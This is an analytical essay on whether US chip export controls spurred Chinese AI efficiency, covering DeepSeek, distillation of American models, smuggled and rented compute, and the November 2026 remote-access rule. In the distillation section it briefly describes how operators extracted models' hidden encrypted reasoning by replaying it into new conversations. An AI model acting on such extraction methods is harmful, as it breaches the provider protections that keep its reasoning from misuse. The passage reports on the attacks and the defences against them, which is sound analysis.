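Economists use the term "induced innovation" for innovation that responds to scarcity. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) traces the idea to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of factors of production (inputs such as labour and machines) encourages inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". The historian H. J. Habakkuk later used a similar argument to explain why nineteenth-century manufacturers mechanised faster in the United States, where labour was scarce, than in Britain. Robert Allen used it to explain why the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and much more slowly in France and India.

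Daron Acemoglu turned this into a more general theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2001), which describes two opposing forces. The price effect encourages innovation that makes better use of scarce factors, because what they produce sells for more. The market-size effect encourages innovation for abundant factors, because more people can use the result. The price effect is stronger when producers can't easily replace the scarce factor with another, because its price then rises steeply. When they can, its price hardly rises and the market-size effect is stronger.

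If a follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, a technique that saves each lab 10 per cent of its compute saves the follower a tenth as many chip-hours as it saves the leader. This is the market-size effect. But each chip-hour is worth more to the follower, which is the price effect. The technique is worth more to the follower than to the leader only if the follower values a chip-hour more than ten times as highly as the leader does.

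Whether a follower has more reason than the leader to develop an efficiency technique depends on what the labs are trying to achieve. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, its loss is about 12 per cent higher. A technique that saves both labs the same share of their compute saves the leader ten times as many chip-hours. If both want the lowest loss, each chip-hour is worth about 11 times as much to the follower, so the follower gains slightly more from the technique. If they want revenue, and revenue grows with the square root of effective compute, a chip-hour is worth only about three times as much to the follower, so the leader has a much stronger reason to develop the technique.

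The theory gives stronger grounds for expecting scarcity to change the direction of innovation than to increase its amount. According to Acemoglu's *Economic Growth Lecture 12* (2009), under fairly general conditions, a larger supply of a factor leads to technical change that favours that factor. A shortage of chips should therefore push technology towards needing fewer of them, but the total amount of innovation could rise or fall. Acemoglu's 2010 paper shows that scarcity encourages technological advances if they reduce the value of one more unit of the scarce factor, and discourages them if they raise that value. In the example, better techniques make an additional chip-hour less valuable to a lab that wants low loss, and more valuable to one that wants revenue.

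The same paper splits the effect of a factor's supply on net output into two parts. For a lab with output Y, compute C and technology θ, this becomes

dY/dC = ∂Y/∂C + (∂Y/∂θ) × (dθ/dC)

More compute affects a lab in two ways. The lab can do more with the same techniques, and it may also choose different techniques, which can help or hurt it. If better technology raises output and a shortage increases innovation, the second effect is negative. The shortage leaves the lab better off only if this loss is also larger than the gain from having more compute with the same techniques.

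A lab that already chooses its techniques as well as possible gains nothing from a small change in them. The second part is then zero, so losing a little compute leaves the lab worse off. Acemoglu proves this for competitive firms that choose their own technology. He also considers economies in which firms benefit from one another's technology without paying, where scarcity can induce innovation that raises output. AI labs learn from one another for free, so this exception could apply to them, but much of the benefit would then go to rivals.

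### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published about a month after DeepSeek released V3's design, argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and that DeepSeek's efficient training methods were a direct result of the controls. According to Brookings, companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't reach the top by adding more of the best chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train models. Brookings concluded that the controls may have been speeding up China's progress, if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate. It also expected China to make its own leading chips eventually, and then to have both the chips and the efficient methods.

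This argument requires that labs with plenty of compute were missing available efficiency gains. Some certainly were available. For example, Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of a small model by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. But Brookings relied on one company's results and had no estimate of what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. Its evidence is consistent with scarcity changing the direction of research, but doesn't establish its conclusion about net benefit.

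Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim replied a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argued that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that American labs pursue them too, producing small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. They accepted that scarcity may encourage work on efficiency, but pointed out that it also limits experiments, so a lab makes fewer discoveries and gets less out of each one. They added that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

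The comparison with start-ups is weak because start-ups usually have less money and fewer researchers as well as fewer chips. The point about experiments is stronger, because a follower with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. It could easily devote a larger share of its research to efficiency and still produce fewer efficient techniques than it would have with more chips.

Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that scarcity caused the efficiency work. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s from before the controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which differed from the unrestricted H100 mainly in having slower links between chips. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from its early access to so much compute. By the time DeepSeek designed V3, the first controls had barely reduced the quality of its chips, although they may have made it harder to buy more and given the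 company reason to expect tighter restrictions. V3 is therefore also poor evidence that tighter controls would fail.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared V3 with the industry's existing rate of progress and denied that DeepSeek's releases weakened the case for export controls. According to DatacenterDynamics, he estimated that costs had historically fallen by about a factor of 4 a year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind the best American models on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two, he said that a training cost about 8 times lower than that of American models developed a year earlier would have been "totally normal".

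Some of Amodei's other figures also support this. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", in an excerpt published by the programmer Simon Willison. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a fifth as much, which is within the factor of 8, though the two companies may not have counted the same things. BGR quotes him as concluding overall that V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a considerably lower cost.

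Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls, so he had an interest in making V3 look ordinary. His argument is still a good reply to the claim that only scarcity could explain so large a saving. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek in particular was on the trend. If Chinese labs had been behind it, DeepSeek could have caught up because of scarcity, skill or other people's papers.

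In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng estimated that China's best labs needed about twice as much compute as the best international ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. That combined factor of 4 is about a year's progress on Amodei's trend. DeepSeek released V3 five months after the interview.

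Amodei also argued that labs with plenty of chips want efficiency because more intelligent models are so valuable that companies immediately put any savings into training better ones. Such a lab doesn't reduce its spending when it finds a more efficient method, so outsiders looking at its training costs may not notice the improvement. DeepSeek's improvements were easier to see because it published the design of V3 and the chip-hours it used.

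### Liang Wenfeng on the chip shortage

When the interviewer asked Liang in 2024 whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he answered that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By then the H800 had been off the market for nine months. His answer is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get, but he did not claim that the ban had made the company more inventive.

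Other parts of the interview give some support to the idea that scarcity changed DeepSeek's direction. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek worked on model design when most Chinese companies were copying the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang said that building human-level AI required new designs that get more capability out of limited resources. He also said such designs were needed to train larger models, which would be a reason for a lab with plenty of chips to work on them too.

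Liang's account of how DeepSeek developed latent attention, the most original technique in V3, has little to do with scarcity. He said a young researcher reviewed how attention methods had developed and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Liang also said anyone at the company could use the training cluster without approval. At least in 2024, DeepSeek seems to have had enough chips for its staff to try speculative ideas.

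In July 2026, minutes and a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors circulated on the Chinese internet. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications between China and the US to computing resources. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the documents at the time of the report. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. This conflicts with ChinaTalk's citation of the analyst Dylan Patel, who had earlier guessed that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 such chips. It is therefore uncertain how scarce the company's compute was at any particular time.

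Liang also makes a version of the Brookings argument in the transcript. In The Low Down's translation, he expects Chinese labs to have a lasting cost advantage over American ones, and says of the American labs that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". If the documents are genuine, Liang believes both that scarcity taught his engineers to save compute and that it is the reason DeepSeek is behind. He was speaking to investors in the company, and both beliefs help to justify spending their money on chips.

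### Forks and research papers after the controls

One company's history can't show how Chinese research as a whole responded. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for a broader pattern in software activity and research papers.

For software, the researchers counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a repository (a project's collection of files) that a user makes in their own account, usually to use or change it. The researchers compared the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, the expanded controls of October 2023 and further export rules in December 2024. Weekly forks of repositories related to large language models rose by 0.143 per repository in the series associated with China and by 0.012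 in the series associated with the United States.

They also counted papers about six ways to save resources: compressing models, fine-tuning only a few parameters, and making inference, training, memory use or small devices more efficient. For each topic, they subtracted the number of American contributions from the number of Chinese ones and compared the difference with its value just before the October 2022 controls. They report that China's relative emphasis rose in areas including compression, inference optimisation and AI on small devices.

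Both results are consistent with a response to the controls, but Jin and colleagues describe them only as associations. Given how they measured each result, many other causes are possible.

The fork data don't record where programmers live, so the researchers assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If those hours are in UTC, the standard time that GitHub uses, the Chinese series includes the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. It also covers 18 hours of the day, while the American series covers 6. If forks arrived evenly through the day, an equal percentage rise everywhere would add three times as many forks to the Chinese series as to the American one. The reported Chinese rise is about 12 times the American one, so the uneven split can't explain all of the difference, but activity in Europe or India could explain some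 of it.

Other events in the same weeks may have affected the results. The comparison covers five weeks on each side of an event, and DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rules, so programmers may have been responding to the model rather than the rules. The week before the October 2022 controls were announced fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, when many programmers were off work, so a return to normal activity would look like a reaction to the controls. The researchers also compared the language-model repositories with unrelated ones, which should remove most of the holiday effect, but the 0.143 figure is for the language-model repositories alone.

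Forks also measure interest in open software, which is only loosely connected to efficiency. A company worried about losing access to American models has good reason to fork an open one, even if it uses compute inefficiently.

The paper counts come closer to measuring research direction, but they are totals, not shares of each country's research. Suppose each country publishes 100 papers on compression in a quarter. If Chinese AI research then doubles and American research grows by half, with no change in the mix of topics, China will publish 200 compression papers and the United States 150. The measure rises from 0 to 50 even though neither country has changed its emphasis. Chinese AI research did grow faster than American research over this period.

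The data start in 2022, only three quarters before the controls, so there is no way to tell whether the difference was already growing. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and the boom it started gave researchers everywhere reasons to make language models cheaper. Many of the search terms, such as "microcontroller" and "mobile device", also pick up work on putting AI into small devices, which has little to do with a shortage of datacentre chips. A better measure would be the share of each country's AI papers that deals with efficiency, starting several years before 2022.

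Evidence about Chinese chip companies doesn't show whether scarcity caused the efficiency work at AI labs. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei for the finding that US restrictions appear to have encouraged China to replace foreign technology with its own. Controls remove a foreign competitor from a domestic chipmaker's market, which gives the chipmaker more sales and more reason to invest. AI labs, however, lose an input, so controls could increase innovation at chip companies while reducing it at AI labs. Even chipmakers may not gain, because separate controls restrict the equipment they need.

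### Other explanations for the efficiency work

A small budget gives a lab the same reason to save compute as a chip ban does. Mistral, a French start-up that faced no ban, released the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in December 2023, five months before DeepSeek-V2. Muon began in a contest on eight rented chips. Both examples support Hicks's general idea that people economise on what is expensive. They also mean that Chinese labs might have done similar work without export controls, because they had less money than OpenAI or Google.

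In DeepSeek's case, the effects of limited money are hard to separate from those of export controls. Liang said in 2024 that money wasn't the problem. According to Zhang, the 2026 minutes mention both the chip restrictions and China's lower investment in AI. They also record Liang saying that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of its new funding on compute. The company had just raised over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Controls also raise the price of the chips that do reach China, so they may be part of the reason DeepSeek's budget looks small.

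Price competition explains later efficiency work better than it explains DeepSeek's early designs. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of running Llama 3 70B. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang told an interviewer that the reaction had surprised him and that DeepSeek had set its price slightly above its costs. V2 already had latent attention and small experts, so the price war can't have caused them. Since then, any Chinese lab that sells access to its models has had to keep its costs low, whatever chips it can buy.

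DeepSeek's founders also had unusual experience. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded with computer models, and Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI. The fund had bought its 10,000 A100s and learned to run them before the controls began. This experience probably explains why DeepSeek was so good at low-level engineering so early. It can't explain the work at Moonshot or Ant Group, which have different origins.

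The worldwide trend toward efficiency explains the most. Many of the ideas in V3 came from researchers at Google, Meta and Nvidia, where export controls had not caused a chip shortage. Chinese labs improved these ideas and often made them work in larger models. Any lab trying to build the best open model, in any country, would have had reason to do much of the same work.

These explanations can all be partly true. Scarcity may have affected how much effort Chinese labs put into efficiency, while foreign research supplied many of the ideas and experienced engineers made them work. Scarcity probably had some effect on the direction of the labs' research, but the evidence isn't good enough to tell how large it was.

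### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Changes in US export rules can help test whether scarcity caused the efficiency work, because a new rule may change which chips a lab can buy without immediately changing its budget or expertise. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which had fast arithmetic but slow links between chips. Later they could buy the H20, which had fast memory but, according to RAND, only about a seventh of the H100's computational performance. If the controls directed research, Chinese labs should have put extra effort first into moving less data between chips, and later into reducing arithmetic.

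DeepSeek's techniques only partly fit the idea that scarcity caused them. V3 limits each token to four servers and avoids splitting matrices between chips, and both choices reduce traffic between chips. But its mixture-of-experts design increases that traffic, which the H800 handled badly. Latent attention saves memory, which the first controls hadn't reduced, and needs more arithmetic. The sparse attention in V3.2 does reduce arithmetic, but any lab whose customers use long texts would want that. GLM-5.4 again saves memory by doing more arithmetic, the opposite of what a lab with H20s should need.

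A few well-known techniques are not enough to show whether scarcity caused the efficiency work, especially since labs use several types of chip and take months to respond to a change. A proper test would sort hundreds of Chinese and American papers by the resource they save, then compare the two countries before and after each export control. A general shortage of money would lead labs to save every resource, while the controls should lead them to focus on whichever resource had just become scarce.

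Another test would compare Chinese labs with labs of similar size in countries that could buy chips freely. Both groups have small budgets and read the same papers, so a larger increase in efficiency work among the Chinese labs after a new export rule would suggest that the controls caused it. Comparing each lab with its own earlier work would remove most of the effect of its founders' expertise.

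To separate the effect of scarcity from that of price competition within China, a study would need to compare Chinese companies with each other, because foreign labs may not face that competition to the same extent. Brookings noted that companies under export restrictions can often use chips located in other countries. If some Chinese companies rented many of these chips and others rented few, but all sold to the same customers at similar prices, a difference in their research would be more likely to come from the difference in chips. The study would also have to account for wealth, because the companies that rented the most chips would probably be the richest.

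In any of these tests, the number of papers would be a poor measure of total innovation, because one paper can describe an improvement worth more than those in ten others combined. Researchers would need to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each technique at several compute budgets.

### Whether the gains made up for the lost compute

Scarcity leaves a lab better off only if it leads to efficiency gains that more than make up for the lost chips. If the controls deprived DeepSeek of three quarters of the compute it would otherwise have had, it would need a fourfold efficiency gain just to break even, and that gain would have to come from techniques it wouldn't otherwise have invented or read about. By Amodei's estimate of the trend, the whole industry takes a full year to become four times as efficient.

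The shortage also makes such techniques harder to find. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that DeepSeek's staff can spend about half their time on research they choose, as long as compute is available. Liang seems less worried about this limit than Lin and Heim. In the transcript, he told investors that exploratory research "needs very few" chips and mainly needs ideas. His claim agrees with Barnett's finding that researchers developed many past techniques with little compute, but it doesn't cover the large tests a lab needs before using an idea in its main model.

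Even if DeepSeek did break even, publishing its techniques would put it further behind American labs than it would have been without the controls. If the techniques in the example give the same gain at every scale and American labs adopt them too, DeepSeek's effective compute relative to theirs would be only a quarter of what it would have been without the controls.

American labs can't get from a paper the practice that DeepSeek's engineers have had in writing efficient software. That skill would be more useful if China later had plenty of chips, as Brookings expected. But a lab with more chips would have gained other experience in the meantime, including how to train much larger models.

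## Other routes to capability: distillation, rented chips and domestic chips

A follower can also catch up without relying much on published ideas or its own efficiency. It can train on the answers of the leader's models, rent the leader's chips in a third country, buy smuggled ones, or use domestic chips. Chinese labs have reportedly done all four. If their models perform well partly because of an American model's answers and Nvidia chips in Malaysia, that performance is weaker evidence that papers and good engineering can make up for missing compute.

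### How distillation works

In distillation, a lab trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google published in 2015, the student copies the probability that the teacher gives to each possible answer. A lab that uses a rival's paid service usually sees only the finished text, so it trains on that. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

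L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text, so the follower needs no new method.

The most valuable outputs include the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to produce good traces, but it takes a lot of compute because most attempts fail. If the student solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, its developer has to generate about 100 attempts to get one correct solution. A teacher that solves the same problem half the time produces a correct solution in about two attempts, which run on the leader's chips.

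DeepSeek measured this advantage in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 by improving an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in two ways. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A copy trained instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1 scored 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek owned both models, so nobody disputes that this distillation was legitimate. DeepSeek also concluded that surpassing the teacher model would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

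Distillation can therefore replace much of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a lab teaches a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. It can't realistically replace pretraining, because pretraining takes far too much text. Collecting 190 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would give a follower 380 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Buying all 33 trillion from a teacher would cost $330 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, while renting the chips to train V4-Pro would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

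A follower can also use distillation to get some of the benefit of work the leader never published. The answers from the leader's model reflect the leader's secret training methods and the practice problems it paid experts to write. But the follower doesn't learn how the leader did this work, so distillation is a poor substitute for absorptive capacity.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of covertly distilling its Claude models and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means the full three months.

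| Lab | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

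The counts add up to about 190 million, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 200 million" in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. They cover periods of very different lengths, so DeepSeek's daily average was more than half of Alibaba's even though its total was much smaller.

The number of exchanges is also a loose measure, because the companies used Claude for different things. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. It also had Claude help with model design and training software, which is closer to engineering help than to distillation. Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected, but also to grade its own models' outputs and filter training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their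 customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as its own. If so, Claude also replaced some of Moonshot's inference compute.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Part of that period falls within the May-to-July count, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

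OpenAI's accusation involves far less traffic. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users used an extraction pattern during spikes on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were one actor. It also said that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

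The operators exploited the way these services store reasoning. The company encrypts the reasoning trace and sends it to the user's software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its work. One method was to paste the encrypted block into a new conversation and ask a model to write out its contents. Anthropic describes a similar attack on Claude. In early July, independent researchers made this kind of attack work against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. Their result supports the technical part of the accusations but does not show who carried out the attacks.

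In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both this claim and Anthropic's accusation could be true, since a better architecture mainly makes pretraining more efficient, while distillation mainly helps after pretraining. OpenAI's evidence is only weak evidence against Moonshot's claim, because the spikes came at the end of July, the month Moonshot released K3, and 16,000 requests is very few for training a large model.

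Both American companies compete with the labs they accuse, and outsiders can't check the accounts and logs behind the attributions. Even if every attribution is right, no one can tell from the number of exchanges how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it doesn't say how large those gains were. To measure the effect of the disputed data, a lab would have to train the same base model with and without it, as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs.

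Until somebody publishes such a test, comparisons between base models are the safest evidence of efficiency. A base model has had pretraining but little or no post-training, so distillation has had less chance to affect it. DeepSeek's claim that V4-Flash beats V3.2 with less compute is based on base models, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it. A finished chatbot's score on a programming test is much harder to interpret.

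American labs have made distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic blocks some of the edits that attackers relied on to make Claude reveal its original reasoning. OpenAI has stopped users from replaying another user's encrypted reasoning. But when Anthropic banned accounts in the earlier campaigns, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Labs that distil can also buy transcripts from resellers who log their customers' conversations. These measures probably make teacher outputs scarcer and worse without stopping the supply.

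### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. The figures appear in a Hindustan Times analysis that doesn't explain IFP's method. The remaining 55 per cent or so would be legal imports and domestic chips.

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, at roughly a third of China's compute. The estimate starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is any mix of chips with the computing power of one H100.) Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

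The two estimates are closer than they look if Epoch AI's total leaves out chips rented abroad, as it seems to. Removing remote access from IFP's total raises smuggling's share from a fifth to about 26 per cent. Epoch AI equates the documented 300,000 with roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Its range for smuggling is then 19 to 57 per cent of the total, which includes IFP's adjusted 26 per cent.

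Remote access is just as hard to measure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be increasing China's compute by over 60 per cent. IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's total, which would be an increase of about 30 per cent. ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, was confident in its total only to within a factor of ten, because so little is known about renting and smuggling.

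A figure for chips owned in China can badly understate what a Chinese lab trained with, because it leaves out chips rented abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Jakarta. Nvidia could not sell those chips to China, but lawyers considered the rental legal at the time.

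Some of the shortage comes from Beijing's block on H200 imports. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, and outperforms any chip Chinese companies can make. It computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. If about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing is keeping out nearly as much compute as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in through 2025. Beijing could let them in whenever the shortage becomes too harmful.

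### Huawei and other domestic chips

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips. It planned to produce around 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, far fewer than customers want, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Those chips would also provide less computing power than the same number of Nvidia's best chips. David Feith writes in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Huawei's Ascend 950PR still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

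Feith also cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's 2026 output equals 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the United States' 6.89 million. This is consistent with Huawei's plan for 750,000 chips. If each has an eighth to a fifth of the power of Nvidia's best chip, together they would equal 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's.

Production is the main constraint. Huawei depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has limited capacity and can't make the most advanced chips, largely because the US controls also restrict chipmaking tools. Memory is a second bottleneck. According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

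Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of weaker chips, which draws on its experience with telecommunications networks. This uses more electricity and puts more load on the links between chips, which mixture-of-experts models already use heavily. Even Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, according to an Epoch AI analysis that the Wall Street Journal cites.

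The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. The domestic share can rise simply because Chinese companies buy fewer foreign chips. For example, if they bought 400,000 domestic and 600,000 foreign chips one year, and 400,000 domestic and 45,000 foreign ones in a later year, the domestic share would rise from 40 to about 90 per cent while the total fell by more than half.

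### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, the United States controlled where its chips went but mostly did not restrict who used them remotely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that this might be deliberate, because renting gave the US government a view of what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers, and left it something to restrict later.

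The rule that took effect on 19 November ended that for data centres abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. TPP is total processing performance, the chip rating explained earlier, and "aggregate" means added up over all the chips. At 15,832 for each H100, the threshold is

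12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The table compares this with some jobs a lab might want to do, again assuming that chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Job | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's test of Muon against AdamW on Moonlight | 3.2 × 10^22 | 30 hours |
| Median set of experiments behind a 2024 technique, from Barnett's data | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 days |
| DeepSeek-V3's training run | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
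| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Llama 3.1 405B's training run | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

The largest American training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold leaves a Chinese lab enough rented compute to test most published ideas one at a time, but too little to train a leading model. The rule mainly removes a complementary asset and leaves much of the lab's absorptive capacity intact. It would still hinder a lab that wants to test ideas at close to the size of its final model.

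The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. A lab could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments or for serving customers, but not for one large training run, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly. BIS can also intervene below the threshold by telling a supplier that a particular sale is too risky, according to The National Law Review (2026).

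The rule also covers access through a middleman, and chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers. It applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, so a lab can't get around the rule by ordering a finished model from a foreign contractor (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent.

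The export rules have gaps. Computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for a feed, can qualify for an exemption. The rules mostly don't cover data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for ways into American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

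The rule also takes effect gradually. According to VOA, BIS guidance of 1 December gives some operators that already served Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will decide case by case. If it grants many licences, Chinese companies could lose little compute.

### First reported effects

Most reports of how the new restrictions have affected Chinese labs rely on unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was less than two weeks old at the end of November, so it can't explain much of the initial delay. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

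Another of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot rents chips to train its models and prefers overseas providers. The source said that losing all overseas access could stretch the company's usual six months between major releases to 12 or more, and guessed that Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027. This is a worst-case forecast, since a lab could lose only some of its access. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

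Another person told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If this is true, the loss of teacher models is less severe, at least until Google and Meta tighten their own defences.

DeepSeek is said to be training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that success would indicate that domestic chips can train frontier models. The evidence would be much weaker if most of the training ran on Nvidia chips and only the final part on Ascend.

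Some of the evidence of a compute shortage is public. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and unnamed sources say it moved the compute to training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July and apologised for usage limits in October. Its shortage therefore began before the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years.

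The largest companies will probably cope best with limited compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and they have profits from other businesses. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax have less of both, although their published techniques made Chinese labs famous for efficiency.

### Telling the effects apart

The restrictions are close to an experiment on how much free ideas help. Chinese labs can still read every paper and download every open model, but they may soon have fewer rented chips and fewer answers from American models. If they keep pace anyway, published ideas and their own efficiency must matter more than sceptics think. Some of their earlier success probably depended on those chips and answers if they fall behind.

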